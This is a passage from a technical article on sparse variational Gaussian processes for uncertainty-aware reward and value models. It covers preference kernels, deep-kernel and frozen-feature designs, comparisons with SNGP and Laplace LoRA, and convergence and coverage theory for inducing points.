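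The noise estimates improve more reliably than the predictions do. On a standard one-dimensional test problem with five inducing points, Bui and colleagues found a learned noise of 0.126 under the old bound and 0.115 under the new one. Bui and Titsias (2025), in *Sparse Gaussian Processes*, then tightened the bound once more by replacing the diagonal matrix $V$ with one made of blocks, so that the correction takes account of how training points in the same block vary together. They compared all the versions with an exact Gaussian process on 5,000 points from Kin40k:

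| | Noise standard deviation, $M = 256$ | Test log-likelihood, $M = 256$ | Noise standard deviation, $M = 512$ | Test log-likelihood, $M = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bound | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Diagonal $V$ | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Tightest block version | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Exact GP | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Each refinement lowers the noise estimate and raises the score. But the exact model's noise estimate for these data was almost zero, and the best bound gave a standard deviation of 0.19 even with one inducing point for every ten observations.

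## Building the approximation on top of a large network

A kernel needs inputs with meaningful distances between them, which raw text does not provide. A large network can provide such inputs by turning a prompt and response into a hidden state $h$, usually a vector of a few thousand numbers. Developers can attach a sparse Gaussian process to the network in three main ways, which differ in how much of the network they treat as certain.

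### Three designs

The simplest design freezes the network and fits an SVGP to its hidden states. The model then treats the hidden states, the kernel settings and the inducing inputs as known, so its variance covers only the function that maps hidden states to rewards. If a sound answer and a subtly wrong one have the same hidden state, the SVGP will give them the same reward, with no uncertainty about the difference, and more labels cannot separate them.

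A deep kernel trains the network and the Gaussian process together. If $h_w(x)$ is the hidden state under network weights $w$, the kernel is $k(h_w(x), h_w(x'))$, and training adjusts both $w$ and the lengthscale to raise the ELBO. The network can therefore learn to give the two answers more distinct hidden states. But *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) points out that the weights are now kernel settings, so training picks a single best value for each, and the variance doesn't include any uncertainty about them.

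Having so many settings also weakens the usual protection against overfitting. With Gaussian noise and $A = K + \sigma^2 I$, the log marginal likelihood is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top A^{-1} y - \tfrac12 \log |A| + \text{const}.$$

When training sets the overall scale of $A$ to its best value, the first term equals $-N/2$ whatever the features are. Better features can then raise the objective only through the determinant, which shrinks as the training points become more correlated. Because the determinant includes the fitted scale, fitting the data well still helps, but a flexible network can also raise the objective by mapping all the points close together. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) reports that the resulting overfitting can be worse than that of an ordinary network. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) adds that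 training on random minibatches reduces this overfitting. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and Salakhutdinov, 2025) lists several ways to fit a deep kernel, ranging from pre-training and then freezing the network to training everything at once.

The remaining design fits a Gaussian process to the errors of a finished model. For a value model, the targets are the observed returns minus the model's predictions. *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (2019) does this with a kernel that compares both the inputs and the model's outputs. On one dataset with 384 input features, this method cut a random forest's error from 9.77 to 9.32. A kernel on the outputs alone did almost as well, at 9.35, and a kernel on the inputs alone gave no improvement. The spread across runs was about as large as the gain, but the pattern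 suggests that a model's own prediction can be more useful to the kernel than hundreds of raw features. *GPEC* (2026) applies the same idea to video captioning, with an SVGP that corrects a learned representation.

Preference data contain no observed errors, because nobody observes the true reward. A developer can still use the finished model's score $r_{\text{net}}$ as the prior mean:

$$f(x,y) = r_{\text{net}}(x,y) + e(x,y), \qquad e \sim \mathcal{GP}(0, k).$$

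Far from the comparisons, the prediction then returns to the network's score instead of zero, while the variance still returns to its prior value. The network may score the comparisons it was trained on more accurately than new ones. If the Gaussian process learns its kernel variance from those same comparisons, it will underestimate the network's errors elsewhere, so it needs to learn the variance from held-out comparisons.

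Some versions leave the network's predictions alone and add only a variance. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives each neuron a Gaussian process whose mean is the neuron's existing activation, then passes the variances on to the output. *Sparse Function-space Representation of Neural Networks* (2023) converts a whole trained network into a Gaussian process with inducing points and uses the network's output as the posterior mean. Developers who have already tested a reward model may prefer these versions because its scores do not change.

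### A recipe for frozen features

For a reward model with 100,000 comparisons and 4,096-dimensional hidden states, the frozen design takes five steps.

1. **Extract the features.** Run every prompt and response through the network once and store the hidden state at the last token. For 200,000 responses in half precision this takes 1.6 GB.
2. **Scale or reduce them.** Standardise each coordinate, and optionally project onto the 100 directions of greatest variance, which makes each kernel value about 40 times cheaper.
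3. **Place the inducing inputs.** Use the k-means centres of the scaled features as $Z$.
4. **Maximise the ELBO.** Learn $m$, $S$ and the kernel settings on minibatches of comparisons.
5. **Predict.** Compute the mean and covariance for all responses to a prompt together, because the covariances are needed for differences.

Scaling matters because the lengthscale has to suit the distances between inputs. Two random points with $d$ independent standardised coordinates are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, or 91 for $d = 4{,}096$. With a lengthscale of 1, their kernel value would be $e^{-4096}$, which a computer stores as zero. Its gradient would also be zero, so the optimiser could not use it to adjust the lengthscale. Starting at $\ell = \sqrt d = 64$ gives a typical kernel value of $e^{-1} = 0.37$.

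In a reward model, projecting hidden states onto their leading directions could discard most of the useful signal. Much of the variance in hidden states may come from the prompt, while the comparisons depend on how two responses to the same prompt differ. Computing the directions from the differences between the paired responses' hidden states would avoid this.

Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, use k-means++ centres as inducing points for preference data and report good performance without learning their locations. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, also keep k-means centres fixed in a value model for a chemical reactor. Fixed centres tie the region of low variance to the data, and in a preliminary study, learning the centres did not improve control.

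When the dataset is small enough for one exact fit, inducing points can be selected after learning the kernel settings. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) does this for a value model, using an exact Gaussian process to learn the settings. It then predicts from the inducing points with the deterministic training conditional, which gives the same predictions as SVGP at fixed settings. Because the noise estimate comes from the exact marginal likelihood, this order should avoid the inflated noise that the variational bound produces.

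### From rewards to comparisons

A comparison involves two function values, whereas the ELBO above assumed one value per observation. The extension is short because a comparison depends only on a difference. For responses $a$ and $b$, let $g(a,b) = f(a) - f(b)$. A difference of jointly Gaussian values is Gaussian, so a Gaussian process on rewards implies one on reward differences. Expanding the covariance gives its kernel:

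$$\begin{aligned}
k_{\text{pref}}\big((a,b),(c,d)\big) &= \mathrm{Cov}\big[f(a)-f(b),\, f(c)-f(d)\big] \\
&= k(a,c) + k(b,d) - k(a,d) - k(b,c).
\end{aligned}$$

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) derives this preference kernel from a model that Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2005. The kernel turns preference learning into ordinary two-class classification on pairs. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of $g$, so the two win probabilities add up to one. The kernel also ensures that $g(a,b) + g(b,c) = g(a,c)$, which rules out cycles in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a different kernel on pairs that keeps the sign rule but permits cycles, for raters whose choices do not follow a single ranking.

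Setting $c = a$ and $d = b$ gives the prior variance of the difference between two scores. This variance is $2s^2(1-\rho)$ if every score has prior variance $s^2$ and the kernel correlation between the two responses is $\rho$. Responses to the same prompt may have very similar hidden states, so $\rho$ may be close to 1. At $\rho = 0.95$, a prior standard deviation of 1.5 for the difference requires $s^2 = 22.5$, so each score has a prior standard deviation of about 4.7.

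The inducing points can remain single responses. Let $k_Z(a)$ be the vector of kernel values between $a$ and the inducing inputs, and let $\delta = k_Z(a) - k_Z(b)$. The approximate posterior of the difference is Gaussian with mean and variance

$$\mu_\Delta = \delta^\top K_{uu}^{-1} m, \qquad v_\Delta = k_{\text{pref}}\big((a,b),(a,b)\big) - \delta^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\delta + \delta^\top K_{uu}^{-1} S K_{uu}^{-1} \delta.$$

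These are the earlier SVGP formulas with $\delta$ in place of $k_*$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expected log-likelihood of one comparison won by $a$ would seem to need an average over two rewards, but it reduces to an integral over one standard Gaussian variable $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log \sigma(f(a) - f(b))\big] = \int \log \sigma\big(\mu_\Delta + \sqrt{v_\Delta}\, t\big)\, \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dt.$$

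The integral has no closed form, but a weighted sum over about 20 values of $t$ is accurate enough. The ELBO is the sum of these integrals over all comparisons, minus the same KL term as before. For small variances the integral is close to $\log\sigma(\mu_\Delta) - \tfrac12 v_\Delta\,\sigma(\mu_\Delta)(1-\sigma(\mu_\Delta))$, so uncertainty lowers the objective most when the responses are evenly matched. With $\mu_\Delta = 1$, the value falls from −0.313 at zero variance to −0.333 at a variance of 0.2.

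Predicting the winner uses the same one-dimensional Gaussian. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) averages the logistic function over a Gaussian reward difference. Houlsby and colleagues, and later Simpson and Gurevych, replace the logistic with the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, which gives the average a closed form, $\Phi\big(\mu_\Delta/\sqrt{1+v_\Delta}\big)$. During training, Simpson and Gurevych linearize $\Phi$ around the current estimate and treat the label as a noisy numerical observation, instead of integrating the log-likelihood. This gives direct update formulas but adds a second approximation. With either training method, the model still approximates a non-Gaussian posterior with a Gaussian.

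The covariance between two scores has a large effect on the intervals. Suppose two rewards have variance 0.4 each and covariance 0.3. Their difference has variance $0.4 + 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.2$, but ignoring the covariance would give 0.8. The table shows the effect when the first response leads by one point.

| How the interval is built | 95% half-width | Interval for the difference | Win probability |
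|---|---|---|---|
| With the covariance | 0.88 | 0.12 to 1.88 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| Scores treated as independent | 1.75 | −0.75 to 2.75 | 0.32 to 0.94 |
| Separate bounds on each score | 2.48 | −1.48 to 3.48 | 0.19 to 0.97 |

Only the interval that includes the covariance lies entirely above zero, so only it supports the conclusion that the first response is better. The last row follows *RewardUQ*, which compares the upper bound of one score with the lower bound of the other. That method is safe when nothing is known about the covariance, but a Gaussian process provides the covariance.

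### What the variance of a single score means

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that uncertainty about a single reward score is not a well-posed quantity. Comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish $r(x,y)$ from $r(x,y) + s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is any function of the prompt alone, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and $s(x)$ cancels. Even infinite data would not determine which version training returns. If several reward models disagree about a score, the disagreement may reflect uncertainty, or the models may have learned different but equivalent functions. Xu and colleagues therefore train a model that reads both responses at once and outputs only the difference in reward.

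For a Gaussian process, the objection is half right. A prior and a likelihood always determine a posterior, even where the data contain no information, so the variance of a single score is well defined. What it means is another matter. Write the reward as $f(x,y) = s(x) + h(x,y)$, with independent Gaussian process priors on the two parts and kernels $k_s$ and $k_h$. For comparisons on prompts $x$ and $x'$, the contribution of $s$ to the preference kernel is

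$$k_s(x,x') + k_s(x,x') - k_s(x,x') - k_s(x,x') = 0.$$

Comparisons give no information about $s$, so its posterior equals its prior. The variance of a single score is therefore $k_s(x,x)$, which the modeller chose, plus the posterior variance of $h$, which data can reduce. When we subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt, $s$ cancels, so the variance of the difference depends only on $h$.

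In the numerical example, the average of the two rewards has variance $(0.4+0.4+0.6)/4 = 0.35$, and half their difference has variance 0.05. Seven eighths of each reward's variance (0.35 of 0.4) is therefore shared between the responses and is irrelevant to which is better.

This affects any method that subtracts a multiple of a score's standard deviation from the reward. Suppose two responses have a shared variance of 1 and individual variances of 0.1 and 0.4. Their standard deviations are 1.05 and 1.18, so their penalties are nearly the same. Without the shared variance, the standard deviations would be 0.32 and 0.63. A developer can remove most of the problem by penalising the uncertainty in the difference between each response's score and that of a reference response to the same prompt.

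Some training algorithms need only differences anyway. Xu and colleagues use one that draws $K$ responses to a prompt and compares each with the average of the others, which gives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(f(x,y_i) - f(x,y_j)\big).$$

The difference between response $i$'s reward and the average reward of the other responses is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian rewards. Its variance is therefore $w^\top C w$, where $C$ is the rewards' $K \times K$ posterior covariance and $w$ has a 1 for response $i$ and $-1/(K-1)$ for the rest. For $K = 8$, a Gaussian process on rewards needs 8 passes through the network, one per response, while a model that reads responses in pairs needs 28 to cover every pair. The pairwise model also has no built-in rule that swapping two responses flips the sign of its output, and Xu and colleagues train on both orders of each pair to counter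 position bias. But it can use details that appear only when the responses are read together.

The scale of the rewards can also be ambiguous. The Bradley-Terry model fixes it by fixing the size of the noise in a choice, but some reward models instead predict an aleatoric noise variance for each response, to capture disagreement among raters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that preferences cannot determine such a model, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same constant leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. They resolve this by adding two labels per response that indicate whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. A Gaussian process with a fixed likelihood avoids this ambiguity, but would have it if the developer made the noise in the comparisons a free parameter.

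### Targets for value models

Value models do not have the prompt-only ambiguity, because returns are on an absolute scale. Their difficulty is the noise, which depends on the training target.

One possible training target is the observed return $G_t$. The usual noise model is $G_t = V(s_t) + \varepsilon_t$, with independent Gaussian noise of constant variance. Chan and colleagues fit their critic this way to about 20,000 records of reactor start-ups and report only the epistemic part of the variance. Their critic estimates the value of taking one action and then continuing as past operators did, so its interval does not account for how returns would change under a new policy.

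The weak assumption is that the noise in different returns is independent. Successive returns share most of their future rewards, since $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. If every reward carried independent noise of the same size, the noise in successive returns would have a correlation of $\gamma$. Chan and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.9$ and runs of 200 steps. At that correlation, 200 returns determine an average about as well as 11 independent ones, so a model that treats all 200 as independent will be overconfident. Language models are an extreme case when $\gamma = 1$ and the only reward comes at the end, because every token of a response then has the same return and a 500-token response provides only one outcome.

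That outcome is often pass or fail, and a Gaussian is then the wrong noise model. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) puts a Gaussian process on prompt embeddings and passes its value through the logistic function to get the probability that the current model solves the prompt. For an SVGP, the expected log-likelihood is again a one-dimensional integral, but over the function's value instead of a difference between two values.

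The alternative is a bootstrapped target, $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$, which uses the model's own estimate for everything after the next step. Such targets are less noisy because only one step is random. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an SVGP over states to estimate them. But regression with Gaussian noise treats $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ as an observation, although it is an estimate that may be wrong in the same direction for many targets. The resulting variance includes the error in fitting the targets but not the error in the targets themselves.

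The algebra of the preference kernel offers a way round this. Instead of plugging in an estimate, the model can treat each reward as a noisy observation of a difference between two unknown values:

$$r_t = V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The right side is linear in $V$, so it has a Gaussian process prior too. For transitions from $s$ to $s'$ and from $z$ to $z'$, its kernel is

$$k(s,z) - \gamma\, k(s,z') - \gamma\, k(s',z) + \gamma^2 k(s',z'),$$

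which for $\gamma = 1$ is the preference kernel. Uncertainty about the next state's value then carries over to the current one. The noise is also uncorrelated from step to step, because given the current state the expected reward plus the discounted next value equals $V(s_t)$ exactly. The noise may still differ in size between states, and this formula assumes that the data come from the policy under evaluation.

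### How the substitutes work

Most uncertainty-aware reward models use a simpler method than an SVGP. Three common substitutes are also Gaussian processes, at least approximately, and their kernels determine the variance far from the data.

The Bayesian linear head keeps the reward model's usual final layer, $r = \theta^\top h$, and puts a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$ on each weight in $\theta$. A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak, with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

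$$H = \sum_{i} w_i\,(h_i^+ - h_i^-)(h_i^+ - h_i^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad w_i = \sigma(\Delta_i)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big).$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\Delta_i$ is the predicted difference between their rewards. The variance of a score is $h^\top H^{-1} h$, and the variance of the difference between two scores is $(h_a - h_b)^\top H^{-1} (h_a - h_b)$. Restricting the method to the last layer keeps it computationally feasible. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply it to about 512 parameters on top of a 70-million-parameter language model, so $H$ has about 262,000 entries, whereas a matrix for all the parameters would have about $5 \times 10^{15}$.

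*RewardUQ* omits the weights $w_i$, as earlier work did, to avoid recomputing them after every update. Each weight is at most 0.25, so setting them all to 1 overstates the information in each comparison at least fourfold. Where data are plentiful, the resulting standard deviation is at most half what it should be. Multiplying the standard deviation by a constant can correct the average error, but not the extra overconfidence in directions where the comparisons were easy to predict and carried little information.

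A linear head corresponds to the kernel $h^\top h'/\lambda$, whose variance depends on the length and direction of $h$ and not on its distance from the data. We can see the difference with one feature by comparing a linear head with $\lambda = 1$ to a squared-exponential kernel of unit variance and lengthscale. Both use the same ten observations with noise variance 1, five at −3 and five at 3.

| Posterior variance at | 0 (between the data) | 3 (at the data) | 6 | 30 |
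|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 9.89 |
| Squared-exponential kernel | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear head's variance is lowest in the gap, where it has no observations, because all lines through the origin are close together there. The variance grows without limit farther from the origin. But many language models normalise the final hidden state, which keeps its length roughly constant. The variance can then rise only when a response's hidden state points in a direction that the comparisons did not cover.

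The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the linear layer with an approximation to the squared-exponential kernel. It passes $h$ through $D$ random cosine waves,

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{2s^2/D}\,\cos(Wh + b),$$

with fixed random $W$ and $b$, and fits a Bayesian linear head to $\phi(h)$. The average of $\phi(h)^\top\phi(h')$ over the random draws is exactly the squared-exponential kernel. With standard normal entries in $W$, as in the version by Xu and colleagues, the lengthscale is 1, so the network has to learn a suitable scale for $h$. SNGP also limits how much each layer can stretch its input, a constraint meant to preserve distances between inputs, though how well learned features preserve them is an empirical question. According to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced the method,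 the variance adds little to the time of a single forward pass.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) contrasts this variance with an ordinary classifier's confidence, which mainly measures distance from the decision boundary. In a reward model, that boundary is a win probability of 0.5.

SNGP's variance, like an SVGP's, grows with distance from the data and then levels off, but it can level off too low because all the training pairs and any new input share the same $D$ random features. Suppose $D = 1{,}024$, the prior variance is 1, and 100,000 comparisons with an average weight of 0.2 are spread evenly over the features. The precision in every direction is then about 20.5, and an input far from all the data gets a variance of 0.05 instead of 1. Real features are concentrated in fewer directions, so the variance far from the data should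 shrink less than this. An SVGP avoids the problem because its variance returns fully to the prior. In the critic that Chan and colleagues built, the median standard deviation on held-out runs was 4.3, and it rises to about 481 far from the inducing points.

The last substitute allows for uncertainty inside the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two small matrices to each of its large weight matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies a Laplace approximation to these adapters, about 6 million parameters in its experiments, and leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) carries the method over to reward models. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) sets out, the calculation treats the network as linear in the adapter weights around their fitted values. If $J(x)$ is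 the gradient of the output with respect to those weights and $\Sigma$ is their approximate covariance, the variance is

$$v(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top.$$

Because the adapters sit throughout the network, this variance includes some uncertainty about the features, whereas a frozen SVGP treats the features as certain. However, the variance corresponds to the kernel $J(x)J(x')^\top/\lambda$ and, like the linear head's variance, does not necessarily grow with distance from the training data. An unfamiliar response gets a high variance only if its gradient is large or points in a direction that the training data left uncertain.

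Two recent methods also use inducing variables but place them on weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan et al., 2026) gives each adapter matrix a small random matrix that controls its distribution. *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Patane et al., 2025) does the same for a network's ordinary weights. Neither stores function values at chosen inputs, so neither has an SVGP's guarantee that the variance returns to the prior far from the inducing points.

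## What theory guarantees about the number of inducing points and the intervals

Some theorems about how many inducing points are enough compare the sparse approximation with the exact posterior. Others compare it with the true function. The second comparison matters more to a user because even the exact posterior's intervals can fail to contain the true function.

### Distance from the exact posterior

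Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2019), in *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression*, use the KL divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors . Let $t = \mathrm{tr}(K_{ff}-Q_{ff})$ be the prior variance that the inducing points leave unexplained, summed over the training inputs. If the observations really come from the model, and nobody used them to choose $Z$, the average divergence satisfies

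$$\frac{t}{2\sigma^2} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \;\le\; \frac{t}{\sigma^2}.$$

The left side is the trace penalty in the collapsed bound, so that penalty alone gives the average divergence to within a factor of two. In the one-observation example, the penalty was 3.16 and the divergence was 3.35.

When the divergence is small, every approximate prediction is close to the exact one. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) proves this for any divergence up to 0.1. If $\gamma$ is twice the divergence, the approximate mean at any input lies within $\sqrt{\gamma}$ exact standard deviations of the exact mean, and the ratio of the two variances lies within $\sqrt{3\gamma}$ of 1. A divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the error in the mean to 14 percent of a standard deviation and the error in the variance to about 24 percent. The proof uses the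 fact that the divergence between two distributions over functions is at least as large as the divergence between their predictions at one input. It is also at least as large as the divergence between their distributions for the difference between two predictions, so the guarantee extends to differences in reward.

However, this requirement is strict. With $N = 100{,}000$, unit prior variance and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the upper bound on the average divergence is 0.1 when $t = 0.01$, which is an average unexplained variance of $10^{-7}$ per training point.

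### Why fast eigenvalue decay permits few points

The eigenvalues of $K_{ff}$ limit how small $t$ can be. Each eigenvalue measures the function's prior variance along one of $N$ independent patterns of values over the training inputs. With $M$ inducing variables, $Q_{ff}$ can reproduce at most $M$ of these patterns, so $t$ is at least the sum of the $N-M$ smallest eigenvalues. The proof that real inducing points come close to this limit has three steps.

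1. **From divergence to unexplained variance.** Bound the divergence by $t/\sigma^2$, as above.
2. **From unexplained variance to discarded eigenvalues.** Draw the inducing points from the training inputs, giving each set of $M$ points a probability proportional to the determinant of its kernel matrix. The determinant is small when points lie close together, so this favours sets that are spread out. On average, $t$ is then at most $M+1$ times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.
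3. **From one dataset to all datasets.** Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the kernel under the distribution that generates the inputs. The discarded eigenvalues of $K_{ff}$ add up, on average, to at most $N\sum_{m>M}\lambda_m$.

Together these steps give

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \;\le\; \frac{(M+1)\,N}{\sigma^2}\sum_{m>M}\lambda_m.$$

The bound grows in proportion to $N$, so $M$ has to increase until the sum of the discarded eigenvalues is small enough to compensate. If the eigenvalues fall geometrically, a few extra points are enough. This is the case for a squared-exponential kernel with normally distributed inputs in one dimension, where each eigenvalue is a fixed fraction $B$ of the one before. With a lengthscale of 1 and unit variances for the kernel and the inputs, $B = 0.382$ and the discarded eigenvalues sum to $0.382^M$. For $N = 100{,}000$ and $\sigma^2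 = 0.1$, 23 inducing points bring the bound below 0.01, and ten times as much data requires only two more. But a lengthscale of 0.1 raises $B$ to 0.905 and the number of points to 240.

In $D$ dimensions, the eigenvalues are products of one-dimensional ones, and many of these products have the same size, so the required number of inducing points grows like $(\log N)^D$. Matérn eigenvalues fall more slowly, as a power of $m$, so the required number grows as a power of $N$. For smoothness 2.5, Burt and colleagues can guarantee that $M$ grows more slowly than $N$ only when the inputs have fewer than five dimensions.

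Sampling inducing points exactly in proportion to the determinant takes a lot of computation, but an approximate sampler can be used instead, which adds a small extra term to the bound. Ridge leverage score sampling takes less computation, about $NM^2$ operations, and favours training points where the posterior variance is high. The results also extend to observations that don't come from the model, as long as their average square stays bounded, but the bound then gains a factor that grows with $N$. For the squared-exponential kernel, this factor changes only the constant in the required number of inducing points, while a Matérn kernel needs many more points.

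Burt and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every choice of inducing points and every set of observations. If $\tilde\lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues of $K_{ff}$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; \frac12\sum_{m>M}\left[\frac{\tilde\lambda_m}{\sigma^2} - \log\!\left(1+\frac{\tilde\lambda_m}{\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

For the squared-exponential kernel with normally distributed inputs, if $M$ grows more slowly than $(\log N)^D$, the divergence grows almost in proportion to $N$. The exponential dependence on dimension is therefore not an artifact of the proof. For Matérn kernels, the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

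A developer can also check the divergence after fitting. Titsias derived an upper bound on the log marginal likelihood in 2014, which takes about as much computation as the ELBO:

$$\mathcal{U} = -\tfrac12\log\lvert Q_{ff}+\sigma^2 I\rvert - \tfrac12\, y^\top\big(Q_{ff}+(t+\sigma^2)I\big)^{-1}y - \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The divergence is at most $\mathcal{U}$ minus the ELBO. Adding points until this difference is small is a better stopping rule than adding them until the ELBO levels off, because the ELBO can stall when the latest point was badly placed.

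### Learning the true function

Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten (2022), in *Contraction rates for sparse variational approximations in Gaussian process regression*, fix a true function and study how fast the approximate posterior closes in on it. A posterior contracts at rate $\varepsilon_N$ if nearly all its probability eventually lies within a slowly growing multiple of $\varepsilon_N$ of the truth. Suppose the true function has smoothness $\alpha$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and $d$ inputs. The best rate that any method can guarantee for all such functions is $N^{-\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$. An exact Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel of the same smoothness achieves it. Nieman and colleagues prove that the sparse version does too if

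$$M \ge N^{d/(d+2\alpha)}.$$

This is roughly the number of patterns that the data can distinguish from noise. The $m$-th pattern is distinguishable only if $N\lambda_m$ exceeds about $\sigma^2$. Matérn eigenvalues fall like $m^{-(1+2\alpha/d)}$, so about $N^{d/(d+2\alpha)}$ patterns meet this condition.

The proof of a good convergence rate only requires the KL divergence to stay below a multiple of $N\varepsilon_N^2$. This bound grows with $N$, so the divergence does not have to vanish. This is enough because the exact posterior gives functions far from the truth a tiny probability, of order $e^{-\delta}$ for some large $\delta$. If the approximation gave them probability $p$, its divergence would be about $p\delta$ or more, so $p$ must be small when the divergence is much smaller than $\delta$.

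In a one-dimensional simulation with $\alpha = 0.6$, Nieman and colleagues set $M$ at the theoretical threshold and increased $N$ from 100 to 3,000. The divergence rose from 14.7 to 68.9, which is about 1.8 per inducing variable at both values of $N$. At $N = 3{,}000$, 40 inducing variables gave intervals hardly wider than the exact ones. With 10, the mean was far too smooth and the intervals were far too wide.

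The squared-exponential kernel seems to need far fewer inducing points, but the $(\log N)^D$ result is for a fixed lengthscale. With a fixed lengthscale, the learning rate is near-optimal for functions as smooth as the kernel. Learning rougher functions at the best rate requires shrinking the lengthscale as data accumulate. In one dimension, Nieman and colleagues then require more inducing variables, about $N^{1/(1+2\alpha)}\log N$.

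### When the intervals cover the truth

In *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2022), Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten study credible sets, the counterpart of intervals for whole functions. A 95 percent credible set contains every function within a certain distance of the posterior mean, measured by the root mean square difference over the inputs. The distance is chosen so that the set holds 95 percent of the posterior probability.

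The set covers the truth when its radius exceeds the error of the mean. Let $c_j$ be the true function's coefficient on pattern $j$, and let $\nu_j = N\lambda_j/(\sigma^2+N\lambda_j)$ be the weight that the model gives to the data, as opposed to the prior, when estimating it. Up to constants,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{radius}^2 &\approx \frac1N\sum_{j\le M}\nu_j + \sum_{j>M}\lambda_j,\\
\text{error}^2 &\approx \frac1N\sum_{j\le M}\nu_j^2 + \sum_{j\le M}(1-\nu_j)^2c_j^2 + \sum_{j>M}c_j^2.
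\end{aligned}$$

A discarded pattern adds its prior variance $\lambda_j$ to the squared radius and its true squared coefficient $c_j^2$ to the squared error. Using too few inducing variables is therefore safe if $\lambda_j \ge c_j^2$ for every discarded pattern.

For a Matérn-like kernel, the size and coverage of the credible sets depend on how smooth the prior is relative to the true function. If the two match in smoothness and $M$ is above the threshold, the sets are about as small as possible, and they cover the truth once enlarged by a slowly growing factor. If the prior is rougher than the truth and $M$ is below the threshold, coverage tends to 100 percent without enlargement, but the sets are wider than necessary. If the prior is smoother than the truth, coverage falls to zero for some functions, and neither adding inducing variables nor multiplying the radius by a constant fixes this.

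These theorems use inducing variables built from the kernel's eigenfunctions, not function values at chosen inputs, and this choice affects overconfidence. Travis and Ray (2023), in *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression*, use the closely related eigenvectors of $K_{ff}$ and show that the sparse variance is then never below the exact one. Projecting the observations onto a retained eigenvector gives the corresponding inducing variable plus noise, with no contribution from the discarded eigenvectors, so the posterior over $u$ is exact. The approximation loses only the information in the observations along the discarded eigenvectors.

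Ordinary inducing points do not separate the patterns in this way, which is why the one-observation example became overconfident. But computing the eigenvectors takes about $N^2M$ operations. With $N = 100{,}000$ and $M = 500$, that is 200 times as many as one step with the collapsed bound.

Nieman and colleagues tested ordinary inducing points in a one-dimensional simulation with 2,500 observations, where the theoretical threshold was 50. With 30 points, the intervals were too wide but contained the true function. With 60 evenly spaced points, they closely resembled the exact intervals. The intervals narrowed near the inducing points, as in the one-observation example.

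### Coverage at a single input

A credible set for the whole function can cover the truth while the interval for one response misses it. Travis and Ray prove results for intervals at a single input, but only when the inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and the prior is a Brownian motion, a random path with no derivatives. The prior's kernel is $c_N\min(x,x')$, where the scale $c_N$ depends on $N$ and sets the effective smoothness $\gamma$, between 0 and 1.

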